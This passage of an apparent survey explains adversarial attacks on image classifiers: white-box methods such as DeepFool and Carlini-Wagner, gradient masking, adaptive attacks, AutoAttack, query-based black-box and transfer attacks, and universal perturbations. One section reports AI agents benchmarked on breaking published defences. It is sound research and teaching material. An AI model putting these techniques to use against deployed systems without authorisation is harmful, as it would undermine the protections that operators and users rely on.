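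A run of 100 steps with 10 restarts needs 1,000 gradients, compared with one for FGSM. The attack can also fail if its steps are too small or too few. Four steps of 0.005 would lower the three-pixel score only to 0.02, and the tester would record the input as robust even though a quarter of the budget is enough to reach the boundary. Steps that are too large can also fail, because the input jumps back and forth past the best point.

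### DeepFool

DeepFool returns to the smallest-perturbation problem but avoids the search over c. The attacker treats the classifier as linear near the current input, and calculates the shortest route to the decision boundary. For two classes this is

δ = −g(x)∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²

For the three-pixel input, g(x) is 0.1 and the gradient of the score is (2, −1, 1), whose squared length is 6. The perturbation is therefore about (−0.033, +0.017, −0.017), with an l2 length of about 0.041. This puts the input exactly on the boundary, so the attacker makes the perturbation slightly larger to cross it.

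The formula is exact here because the boundary is flat. In a neural network the boundary curves, so the attacker moves the input to where a flat boundary would be, recalculates and repeats until the output changes. With more than two classes, the attacker estimates the distance to every other class in each round and moves the input towards the nearest. This requires computing a gradient for each class considered, but a few rounds are often enough.

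DeepFool is untargeted, since the attacker accepts whichever class is nearest. Carlini and Wagner describe it as efficient and say it finds closer adversarial examples than L-BFGS. However, it stops at the first error it reaches, and there may be a closer one in another direction. On Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations had an average l2 size of 0.91, compared with 0.32 for their own attack.

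### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the general form of the L-BFGS attack and asked which function should stand in for "the output is wrong". A neural network normally produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then applies the softmax function, which converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss in the L-BFGS attack depends on these probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that it was better to use the logits directly:

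f(x′) = max(largest logit of any class except t − logit of t, −κ)

Here x′ is the altered input. The first part is the margin by which the target class is losing. With κ set to 0, f is positive while another class has the highest logit and zero once t has caught up. The attacker then minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

In the three-pixel example, the margin is the score g. If c is below about 0.033, the best perturbation stops short of the boundary. For every larger value of c, it ends exactly at the boundary, with the same length of 0.041 that DeepFool gave. The L-BFGS attack reached this point only with c = 15, because its loss, unlike the margin loss, keeps falling as confidence grows after the output has changed.

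An attacker who wants a more confident error can raise κ. With κ = 0.2, the search continues until the three-pixel score reaches −0.2, and the perturbation grows to 0.122. Confident errors are useful when the attacker plans to try the altered input on another model.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions on MNIST, and the quality of the best and the worst differed by a factor of about three. Some of the functions based on probabilities failed for many images because softmax probabilities barely change near a confidently classified image but change very quickly near the boundary. In one case, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and a half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to get the search moving was far too large later on, so distance had little effect and the search moved too quickly towards the target class. The logits change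 at a much steadier rate between the two images.

An attack must also keep pixel values within the valid range. Clipping them after each step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the optimiser change w freely. They then rounded the final pixels to the 256 levels used in image files. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, and when it did, they adjusted one pixel at a time until the attack worked again.

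For the l0 norm, they ran the l2 attack, froze a pixel that contributed little to the result, and repeated until the attack failed. On the three-pixel input, only the first pixel would still change. For the l-infinity norm, they penalised every change above a threshold and gradually lowered the threshold. They did this because penalising only the largest change had made the search alternate between two pixels, as reducing the change to one left the change to the other as the largest.

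The table gives the average l-infinity size that each attack needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with the success rate in brackets. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Images | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| ImageNet | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |

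Most of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking several steps, as iterative FGSM does. The Carlini-Wagner attack adds a smaller improvement, and in one comparison it did slightly worse than iterative FGSM. When the attacker could choose the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM needed an average perturbation of 0.0078 and Carlini-Wagner needed 0.0092.

The attack's main drawback is that it is slow. When Carlini and Wagner compared the seven functions, they tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 steps for each value, although 1,000 steps were usually almost as good. They estimate that their l2 and l-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. Even so, no attack took more than a few minutes per image, so the delay matters little to someone who wants to alter a particular image.

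### Defences that hide the gradient

All five attacks depend on a useful gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless can appear to work even though the adversarial examples still exist.

For example, suppose we multiply the three-pixel model's weights and bias by 1,000. The score rises from 0.1 to 100, but every input's score keeps its sign, so the classifier gives the same answers as before. The probability it gives class A is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic may round it to exactly 1. If it does, the gradient of the loss is zero, and FGSM and PGD leave the input unchanged. A tester who looked only at the results of these attacks would conclude that the model had become robust.

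Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature, often 100. The defender then trains a second network of the same architecture to reproduce the first one's probabilities, dividing its logits in the same way, and removes the division before using the second network. In early tests, this reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

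Carlini and Wagner showed that the second network had learned to offset the division by producing much larger logits. The average total size of its logits was 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Without the division, the softmax function gave nearly all the probability to one class, so the gradient rounded to zero and L-BFGS and DeepFool failed. L-BFGS worked again once the attacker used the logits or restored the division.

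Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried. The defence increased the average l2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is not trivial, but the perturbations remained small, and the defence fell far short of the original claim. FGSM still failed after the attacker restored the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

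Researchers call this problem gradient masking or obfuscated gradients, and it has many other causes. A defence may round or compress the image before classifying it, add randomness, or run its own optimisation on each input. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later studies found ineffective. They say gradient masking is the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness.

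### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs for a particular defence, knowing how the defence works. The tester finds out which part blocks the usual attack and changes the attack to get round it.

Suppose the defender of the three-pixel model rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the input. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so a tiny change to a pixel has no effect and the gradient is zero. The tester can keep the rounding on the forward pass but leave it out on the backward pass, which gives the original gradient. With a budget of 0.1, the altered input is again (0.4, 0.3, 0.7), which rounding doesn't change, and the score is −0.3. This method, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works for many kinds of preprocessing because the output of the preprocessing is usually close to its input.

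If a defence is randomised, a tester can average the gradient over many runs. If a second model detects and rejects adversarial examples, the tester can add the detector's score to the loss and fool both models. The tester can also ignore the defended model's gradient and design the attack on a similar model without the defence. Carlini and Wagner did this against defensive distillation, and adversarial examples made with a high κ on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one.

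Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and their strength depends on the tester. A defence's developers have little incentive to find the best attack on it. So researchers also needed a strong test that anyone could run in the same way.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to meet this need, and it remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. The user supplies the model, the norm and the budget, and does not have to choose step sizes or other settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks:

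- An untargeted version of PGD, called Auto-PGD, uses the ordinary loss and adjusts its own step size as it goes.
- A targeted version of Auto-PGD uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a target class, using a linear approximation of the boundary much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

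An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The combination protects against the failures that misled earlier tests. In its untargeted form, the difference of logits ratio is

−(logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the ratio's numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Inflated logits like those from defensive distillation therefore cannot make this loss vanish. If a defence hides its gradient in some other way, Square Attack may still succeed.

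AutoAttack usually finds more errors than PGD alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet models with both, using 100 steps of PGD and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. For eleven models, robust accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. This difference can change which model looks more robust. One network had a robust accuracy of 48.4 per cent under PGD and another had 46.0, but under AutoAttack the first had 42.4 per cent and the second had 43.1.

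### The most robust models so far

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers, based mainly on AutoAttack. Its founders, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), restrict entry to models that have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and do not run an optimisation while classifying. They argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They also accept results from adaptive attacks and record the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

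On CIFAR-10, the l-infinity budget lets an attack change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. In April 2026 the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 73.71 per cent, for a 2024 model trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The model classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The model that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent, and an ordinarily trained network has 0.

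The ImageNet budget is half as large, at 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in July 2026 was 62.12 per cent, for a model that classified 78.80 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Bunzel also found that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the ranking may not include the best recent work.

The ImageNet figure may be too high. The leading model uses MeanSparse, an addition to a finished network that suppresses small variations in its internal values. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench has results from adaptive attacks on two MeanSparse models, as well as on a defence that adds a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE), a layer meant to pull altered inputs back towards stable points:

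| Defence added | Robust accuracy before the addition | After it, under AutoAttack | After it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on an earlier model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In all three cases, the added defence seemed to make the model more robust under AutoAttack. Under an attack designed for that defence, however, the model was less robust than the original had appeared without it. The testers used BPDA against MeanSparse. For the ODE layer, they made adversarial examples on the network without the layer, then used them against the full network.

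The comparison is uneven, because researchers may have searched less hard for attacks on the original models, but it shows that a gain of one or two points under AutoAttack is weak evidence for a new defence. Each of these robust accuracies is only an upper bound for that model, since a better attack could lower it.

### AI agents as attackers

Because adaptive attacks take so much expert work, researchers have tested whether language models can do this work. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench from published defences for image classifiers. They searched more than 600,000 papers, found 211 suitable defences with public code, and tried to run each one. They could not get most of them running within a few hours, often because the code relied on outdated software. The final set had 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simpler versions from a self-study course, with short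 code that is easy to analyse.

An AI agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It has to return altered images within that limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This makes the result easy to check, whatever method the agent used.

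General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that followed the steps a human expert would take, and recorded how many of the 51 real defences it got through at each step. The figures are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
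| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work and break the defence | 11 |

Many attempts failed before the agent had computed any gradient, because research code can be difficult to run. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. Other attempts failed because of hidden gradients. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one that added up the pixels. The code ran, but the result was useless for finding adversarial examples. Agents that got a misleading gradient at the PGD stage never found the correct fix.

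The results improved within months. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79 per cent of the course exercises and 30 per cent of the real defences. The strongest combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the exercises and 37 per cent of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent of the exercises, almost as many as Opus 4, but only 13 per cent of the real defences, so performance on the exercises' tidy code was a poor guide to performance on research code.

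A successful attack in this test does not always prove that the published defence is broken, because some implementations were simplified or used poor settings. A language model may also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

Even the first tests cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Language models have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so the 37 per cent figure probably understates what agents can now do. A developer could run such an agent on a new defence before publishing it, which would cost far less than hiring an expert to design an adaptive attack.

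## Designing an attack without seeing inside the model

An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute its gradient, but may still be able to send it inputs and study the outputs. Some services return a score for every class, while others return only a label. An attacker can also design the perturbation on a different model, without querying the target, and rely on transfer, meaning that the same perturbation also fools the target.

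Queries take time and cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that Clarifai, an image recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its models, so a million queries would cost at least $2,400. A service may also limit the rate of requests or block an account that sends thousands of similar images. Researchers therefore compare these attacks by the number of queries as well as the success rate.

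### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose an attacker faces the three-pixel classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.5, but sees only the probabilities it returns. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), these are 52.5 per cent for class A and 47.5 per cent for class B. The difference between their logarithms is 0.1, which is the score. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 changes the score to 0.12, and lowering it by 0.01 changes the score to 0.08. The score differs by 0.04 over a distance of 0.02, so its rate of change is 2. Repeating this for the other two pixels gives −1 and 1. These six queries give the attacker the whole gradient, which is enough to use any white-box attack that needs only gradients.

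Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied this idea, known as zeroth-order optimisation, to neural networks. They estimated the rate of change for pixel value i as

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the attacker's loss, eᵢ is a change of 1 to that value alone, and h is 0.0001. They adapted the loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack, using log probabilities in place of logits. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so the attacker loses nothing by the substitution.

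Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per input value. An image for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, has 268,203 values, so each gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. To reduce the number of queries, Chen, Zhang and colleagues updated only 128 randomly chosen values at a time. They also searched for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to cover the image. With at most about 384,000 queries per image, they made Inception-v3 misclassify 88.9 per cent of 150 images. The perturbations had an average l2 size of 1.20, about three times that of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack.

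Targeted attacks on this network took much longer. The researchers picked a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make the network label it "grand piano". They first succeeded after 15,227 steps, or nearly four million queries.

Natural evolution strategies reduce the cost by settling for a rough estimate of the gradient. The attacker draws a random direction u, with an independent Gaussian value for every pixel, and queries the model at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small step. After n such pairs, the estimate is

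(1/2nσ) × the sum of [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where P is the probability of the target class. A direction that raises P a lot gets a large weight, one that makes no difference gets none, and one that lowers P gets a negative weight.

Two directions can give a usable gradient estimate for the three-pixel model. Its score rises at a rate of 2 along (1, 1, 1) and at a rate of 4 along (1, −1, 1). Multiplying each direction by its rate and averaging the results gives (3, −1, 3). The true gradient is (2, −1, 1), so the estimate is inexact, but all three signs are right, which is enough for PGD with an l-infinity budget.

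Ilyas and colleagues combined this estimate with PGD to attack Inception-v3, using an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a random target class for each of 1,000 images. The attack succeeded on 99.2 per cent of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They also tested an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the top class and its score. It starts from a picture of the target class and gradually blends in the original image, keeping the target class as the model's top prediction. This succeeded on 93.6 per cent of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used the same approach for a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some of its classes.

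### Keeping the random changes that help

The gradient-free test in AutoAttack comes from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). The attacker starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image. Each stripe raises or lowers each colour channel by epsilon, at random. The attacker then repeats these steps until the label changes:

1. Choose a square at a random position. The first squares cover about 5 per cent of the image, and later ones are smaller.
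2. In each colour channel, set the perturbation inside the square to plus or minus epsilon at random.
3. Send the image to the model and read the scores.
4. Keep the change if it has reduced the correct class's lead over the next best class. Otherwise, undo it.

The table gives the results for three ImageNet classifiers, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The attacks were untargeted, so the query counts are not comparable with those for targeted attacks.

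| Network | Images on which the attack failed | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images. The attacker draws the stripes before seeing any of the model's output, so they are random noise, but of an unusually harmful kind. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they had found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them.

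The squares are also designed for convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small filters to every part of the image. A square can contain more complete filter windows than any other shape with the same area, so changing it can have a large effect on the layer's output. On ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares of a single sign per channel, and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

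Square Attack can succeed when misleading gradients cause PGD to fail. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, attacked with an l2 budget of 2.5, robust accuracy was 36.0 per cent under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4 per cent under a single run of Square Attack.

### Following the boundary with labels only

A label gives the attacker much less information than a score. The three-pixel model outputs A whether the score is 0.12 or 0.08, so the attacker learns nothing from small changes to the original input. Attacks that use only labels therefore start with an input that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original.

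Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from an image of random pixels or, for a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class. In each round, the attacker takes a random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original image, and then a small step towards it. The attacker keeps the new image if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label, so the attacker shortens the steps if far fewer do.

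The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks, but on ResNet-50 it needed an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward ones. An attacker can often stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the image looked to people like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labelled it a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities, although most of the perturbations were larger and some were slightly visible.

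The Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use failed steps as well as successful ones to estimate the gradient's direction:

1. The attacker tries points between the current image and the original, halving the interval each time, to find one just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. From there, the attacker takes a tiny step in each of about 100 random directions. The attacker multiplies a direction by +1 if the label is still wrong and by −1 if it is correct, then averages the results.
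3. The attacker moves the image in this average direction, further into the misclassified region, and returns to the first step.

Roughly half of the tiny steps taken from the boundary cross it. In the average, the parts of the steps that run along the boundary tend to cancel, while the parts that point across it add up. As the steps get smaller, the expected average approaches the direction of the gradient. Far from the boundary, all the tiny steps would give the same label, so the average would be useless.

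The table shows the median l2 size of the perturbations that the two attacks had reached on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

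An l2 size of 0.84 means that each value typically changes by about half a brightness level out of 255. On CIFAR-10, about 70 per cent of the adversarial images were within the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 after 1,000 queries. Targeted attacks on ImageNet still needed many queries, and 25,000 were not enough to match a white-box attack.

When the model returned no scores, Ilyas and colleagues instead added random noise to many copies of the current image and used the share that the model assigned to the target class as a substitute for the probability of that class. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images, but it needed a median of 2.7 million queries per image. That many queries would take 25 hours at 1,800 requests a minute, the limit that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright give for Google's service.

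Later work has looked for ways to compare directions with fewer queries. In *ADBA* (2024), the attacker tests two directions at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better. This avoids having to find the exact distance to the boundary along each direction.

### Random candidates and selection

These attacks all draw random candidates, most of which would do little harm on their own. Brendel and colleagues note that moving along one random direction until the label changes produces perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those from typical attacks. The attacks do better because they use the model's answers to keep, discard or weight the candidates. In natural evolution strategies, for example, every random direction is paired with its opposite, so the directions would sum to zero if they were unweighted. Weighting them by the model's scores makes the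 sum approximate the gradient.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares selected and unselected changes to the inputs of networks for nuclear engineering. The attacked networks are neural operators, which learn to reproduce the results of a slow physics simulation, in this case of a heat exchanger. The input has 102 numbers: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat flux through the wall at 100 points. The output gives the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. Four network designs had errors of 1.3 to 1.5 per cent on unaltered test cases.

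The attacker could replace a few of the inputs with any values within one standard deviation of the training average. Because the output has no label to change, the researchers counted an attack as successful if

‖new output − original output‖ / ‖original output‖ > 0.3

or, in words, if the prediction moved by more than 30 per cent.

An attacker who can see only a model's outputs can use differential evolution to search for input changes that shift its prediction. When altering three inputs, one such attack started with 120 random candidates, each specifying three inputs and their new values. It made new candidates by taking the best one so far and adding a random multiple of the difference between two others. A new candidate replaced an old one if it moved the prediction further. The search ran for up to 150 rounds.

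Differential evolution succeeded on 94.5 per cent of 310 test cases against a design called S-DeepONet, while random changes to three inputs, within the same limits, succeeded on 1.0 per cent. S-DeepONet was the most vulnerable of the four designs in this setting. On the other three, differential evolution succeeded on 13.1 to 25.2 per cent of cases and random changes on 0 to 1.9 per cent.

The gap is large, but differential evolution could test about 18,000 candidates per case, while the random comparison used 50. If every case had the same small chance of success on each random draw, a success rate of 1 per cent after 50 draws would rise to about 97 per cent after 18,000. The true figure could be much lower, because some cases are probably harder than others. Still, the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from the way differential evolution makes candidates and how much comes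 from trying more of them.

This doesn't weaken the case for selection, since keeping the best of 18,000 random draws would also be an attack guided by the model's outputs. There is separate evidence that the search found real weaknesses. Of the 100 heat values, it most often altered the ones to which S-DeepONet was most sensitive, as measured by the gradient, with a correlation of 0.99.

The 30 per cent threshold measures how much the prediction changes, not how wrong it is. If the fluid actually entered faster, the correct output would change too. Roy and colleagues consider an attacker who falsifies sensor readings while the real conditions stay the same, which would make the new prediction wrong. But even a perfect simulation would give wrong results from false readings, so some of the measured change may not be due to a flaw in the network.

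### Building the perturbation on another model

An attacker can use transfer to avoid most or all queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, or downloads one that does the same task, and runs a white-box attack on it. An attacker with little data can use the target to label more. In a method from Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, the attacker trains a substitute on a few labelled images, uses it to generate new ones, sends these to the target for labels and trains the substitute again.

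Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with their own. Their substitutes had the same architecture as the target but started from only 150 images. The table shows how often each attack fooled the target.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the substitute | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner on the substitute | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
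| ZOO on the target itself | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |

FGSM could make very large perturbations here, with epsilon at 0.4, which helps to explain its higher untargeted success rates. A substitute trained on more data would probably have done better. Brendel and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which perturbations made using several substitutes at once succeeded on up to 100 per cent of images in some settings.

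Linear models show why transfer is possible. Suppose the attacker uses FGSM on a linear substitute to lower the target's score. The score falls by

ε × (total size of the target's weights whose signs the substitute has right − total size of those it has wrong)

The three-pixel model has weights (2, −1, 1) and a score of 0.1. A substitute with the wrong sign for the third pixel produces the perturbation (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1), which lowers the score to −0.1 and still changes the output. A substitute with the wrong sign for the first pixel produces (+0.1, +0.1, −0.1), whose effects cancel, so the score stays at 0.1. The attack can work even if the substitute has some signs wrong, but it needs the right signs for enough of the pixels that strongly affect the target's score.

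When inputs have many pixels, a substitute model can be useful even if the signs of its weights match the target's only slightly more often than chance. If the target has 784 weights of equal size and the substitute has 55 per cent of the signs right, the transferred perturbation has 10 per cent of the effect of a white-box one. A perturbation with random signs typically has about 3.6 per cent of that effect, and is as likely to raise the correct class's score as to lower it.

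Two networks trained for the same task often agree much more than this, because they learn many of the same features from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that such networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. Their decision boundaries then lie in similar places, and a perturbation that goes well past one boundary is likely to cross the other too. This is why Carlini and Wagner recommend a high κ for transfer.

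The complexity of the substitute matters for the same reason. A very flexible network can have small bends in its decision boundary that the target lacks, and an attack that exploits them will not transfer. A simpler or smoother substitute has fewer of these bends. Using several substitutes also helps, because a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to depend on something they share.

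Targeted attacks transfer less often because both models must make the same wrong prediction. Two networks may both have a boundary close to an image of a cat, but the class on the other side may be "dog" in one and "fox" in the other. Differences in architecture can also prevent transfer. Roy and colleagues retested single-input changes that had worked on S-DeepONet, and 83 per cent succeeded on it again, but only 2 to 6 per cent succeeded on the other three designs. A defender can also reduce transfer by training the target model on adversarial examples made with several other models. Brendel and colleagues report that this stopped nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition, although it does not remove the target's own weaknesses.

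### Transfer to vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written request, and answer in text. They differ from image classifiers in training and output, so they are a demanding test of transfer. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested transfer to twelve of these models, including open and closed ones. The researchers made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 classifier using four existing attacks, with and without LI-Boost, an addition meant to improve transfer. They then asked each vision-language model to name the main object in the image with a single noun.

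LI-Boost made the attacks transfer better to both open and closed models. The researchers concluded that LI-Boost exploits features that are not specific to one model. This fits the shared-features explanation, since the attacker had neither the target's weights nor a substitute model of the same type.

They also asked for captions and used another model, GPT-4o, to rate how much the meaning differed from that of the original caption. This tests whether the attack affects more than object naming, but the score is not an error rate, because a caption can change its emphasis and still describe the picture correctly.

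An attack may not transfer even when the substitute is the same type of model as the target, because the perturbation may depend on peculiarities of the substitute. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) addresses this problem for models trained on paired images and text.

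## Attacks that must work on many inputs, in the physical world or on text and programs

An attack is easiest when the attacker only has to alter a single image file that goes straight to the model. A sticker on a road sign has to work from many distances, and an altered program still has to run. These requirements change what the attacker can alter and what the search maximises.

### One perturbation for many images

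Universal perturbations, which an attacker can add to many different images, are easy to find for a linear classifier. In a neural network, the direction of the shortest path across the decision boundary can differ between images, so it was not obvious that small universal perturbations would exist.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such perturbations for six ImageNet networks. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of images:

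1. Add v to the next image. If this already changes the label, move on.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image across the boundary.
3. Add this change to v. If v is now over the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the budget.

The algorithm makes several passes through the images and stops when v changes the labels of a chosen share of them. A change to v that helps with one image can undo progress on another, so the method works only if many images need similar changes.

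The perturbations computed from 10,000 images, with an l-infinity budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255, changed the labels of 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. This fooling rate counts all changed labels, including those of images that the network had misclassified before the attack, so it differs slightly from an error rate. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30 per cent of GoogLeNet's labels. The perturbations also transferred between networks, with the one made for VGG-19 changing 53.6 to 73.5 per cent of the labels on the other five.

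Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the VGG-F network this way, a newly computed perturbation had a fooling rate of 76.2 per cent, down from 93.7. A second round of training did not lower the rate further.

They also compared universal perturbations with random ones on the CaffeNet network. Each perturbation had an l2 size of 2,000, about 4 per cent of that of a typical image, or roughly five brightness levels per pixel value.

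| Perturbation of l2 size 2,000 | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 10% |
| Random direction within a chosen 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
| Universal perturbation | 85% |

The subspace in the second row comes from an experiment on the shape of the decision boundary. For each of many images, the researchers computed the smallest adversarial perturbation, which meets the boundary at a right angle. They scaled these perturbations to the same length and made them the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the directions that the columns have most in common, and each direction's singular value measures how strongly the columns share it.

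The singular values fell quickly, so most of the perpendicular directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input, which has about 150,000. If the boundaries near different images were unrelated, the singular values would have fallen slowly, as they do for a matrix of random columns.

The researchers drew a random perturbation from the subspace spanned by the first 100 of these shared directions. It changed the network's label for 38 per cent of images not used to find the subspace. This perturbation is only partly random, because choosing the subspace requires knowledge of the network. The experiment suggests that shared boundary directions explain much of the advantage over ordinary noise, and that the algorithm gains the rest by choosing a good direction within the subspace.

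### Disturbing a hidden layer

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) looked for a universal perturbation that would change the output of a hidden layer as much as possible, without using the class scores.

A layer's Jacobian, J, is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input value. A small perturbation δ changes the layer's output by about Jδ. The task is to find the δ of a given size that makes Jδ largest. This δ is called a singular vector of J.

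Suppose a layer has three input pixels and two outputs, and its Jacobian has the rows (2, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 0). The attacker may change each pixel by 1 in either direction. Raising all three pixels by 1 changes the outputs by (2, 0), while the pattern (+1, −1, +1) changes them by (4, 2), the largest possible change.

With three pixels, the attacker can try all eight sign patterns, but a photograph has far too many. The power method finds a good pattern by repeating one operation:

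δ ← the signs of Jᵀ(Jδ)

Jᵀ is the Jacobian with its rows and columns exchanged. Starting from δ = (1, 1, 1), Jδ is (2, 0) and Jᵀ(Jδ) is (4, −2, 2), whose signs give (+1, −1, +1). Another round gives the same pattern, so the search stops. This is the simplest version of the method. In most of their experiments, Khrulkov and Oseledets used a different norm for the layer's output, which gives more weight to its largest changes.

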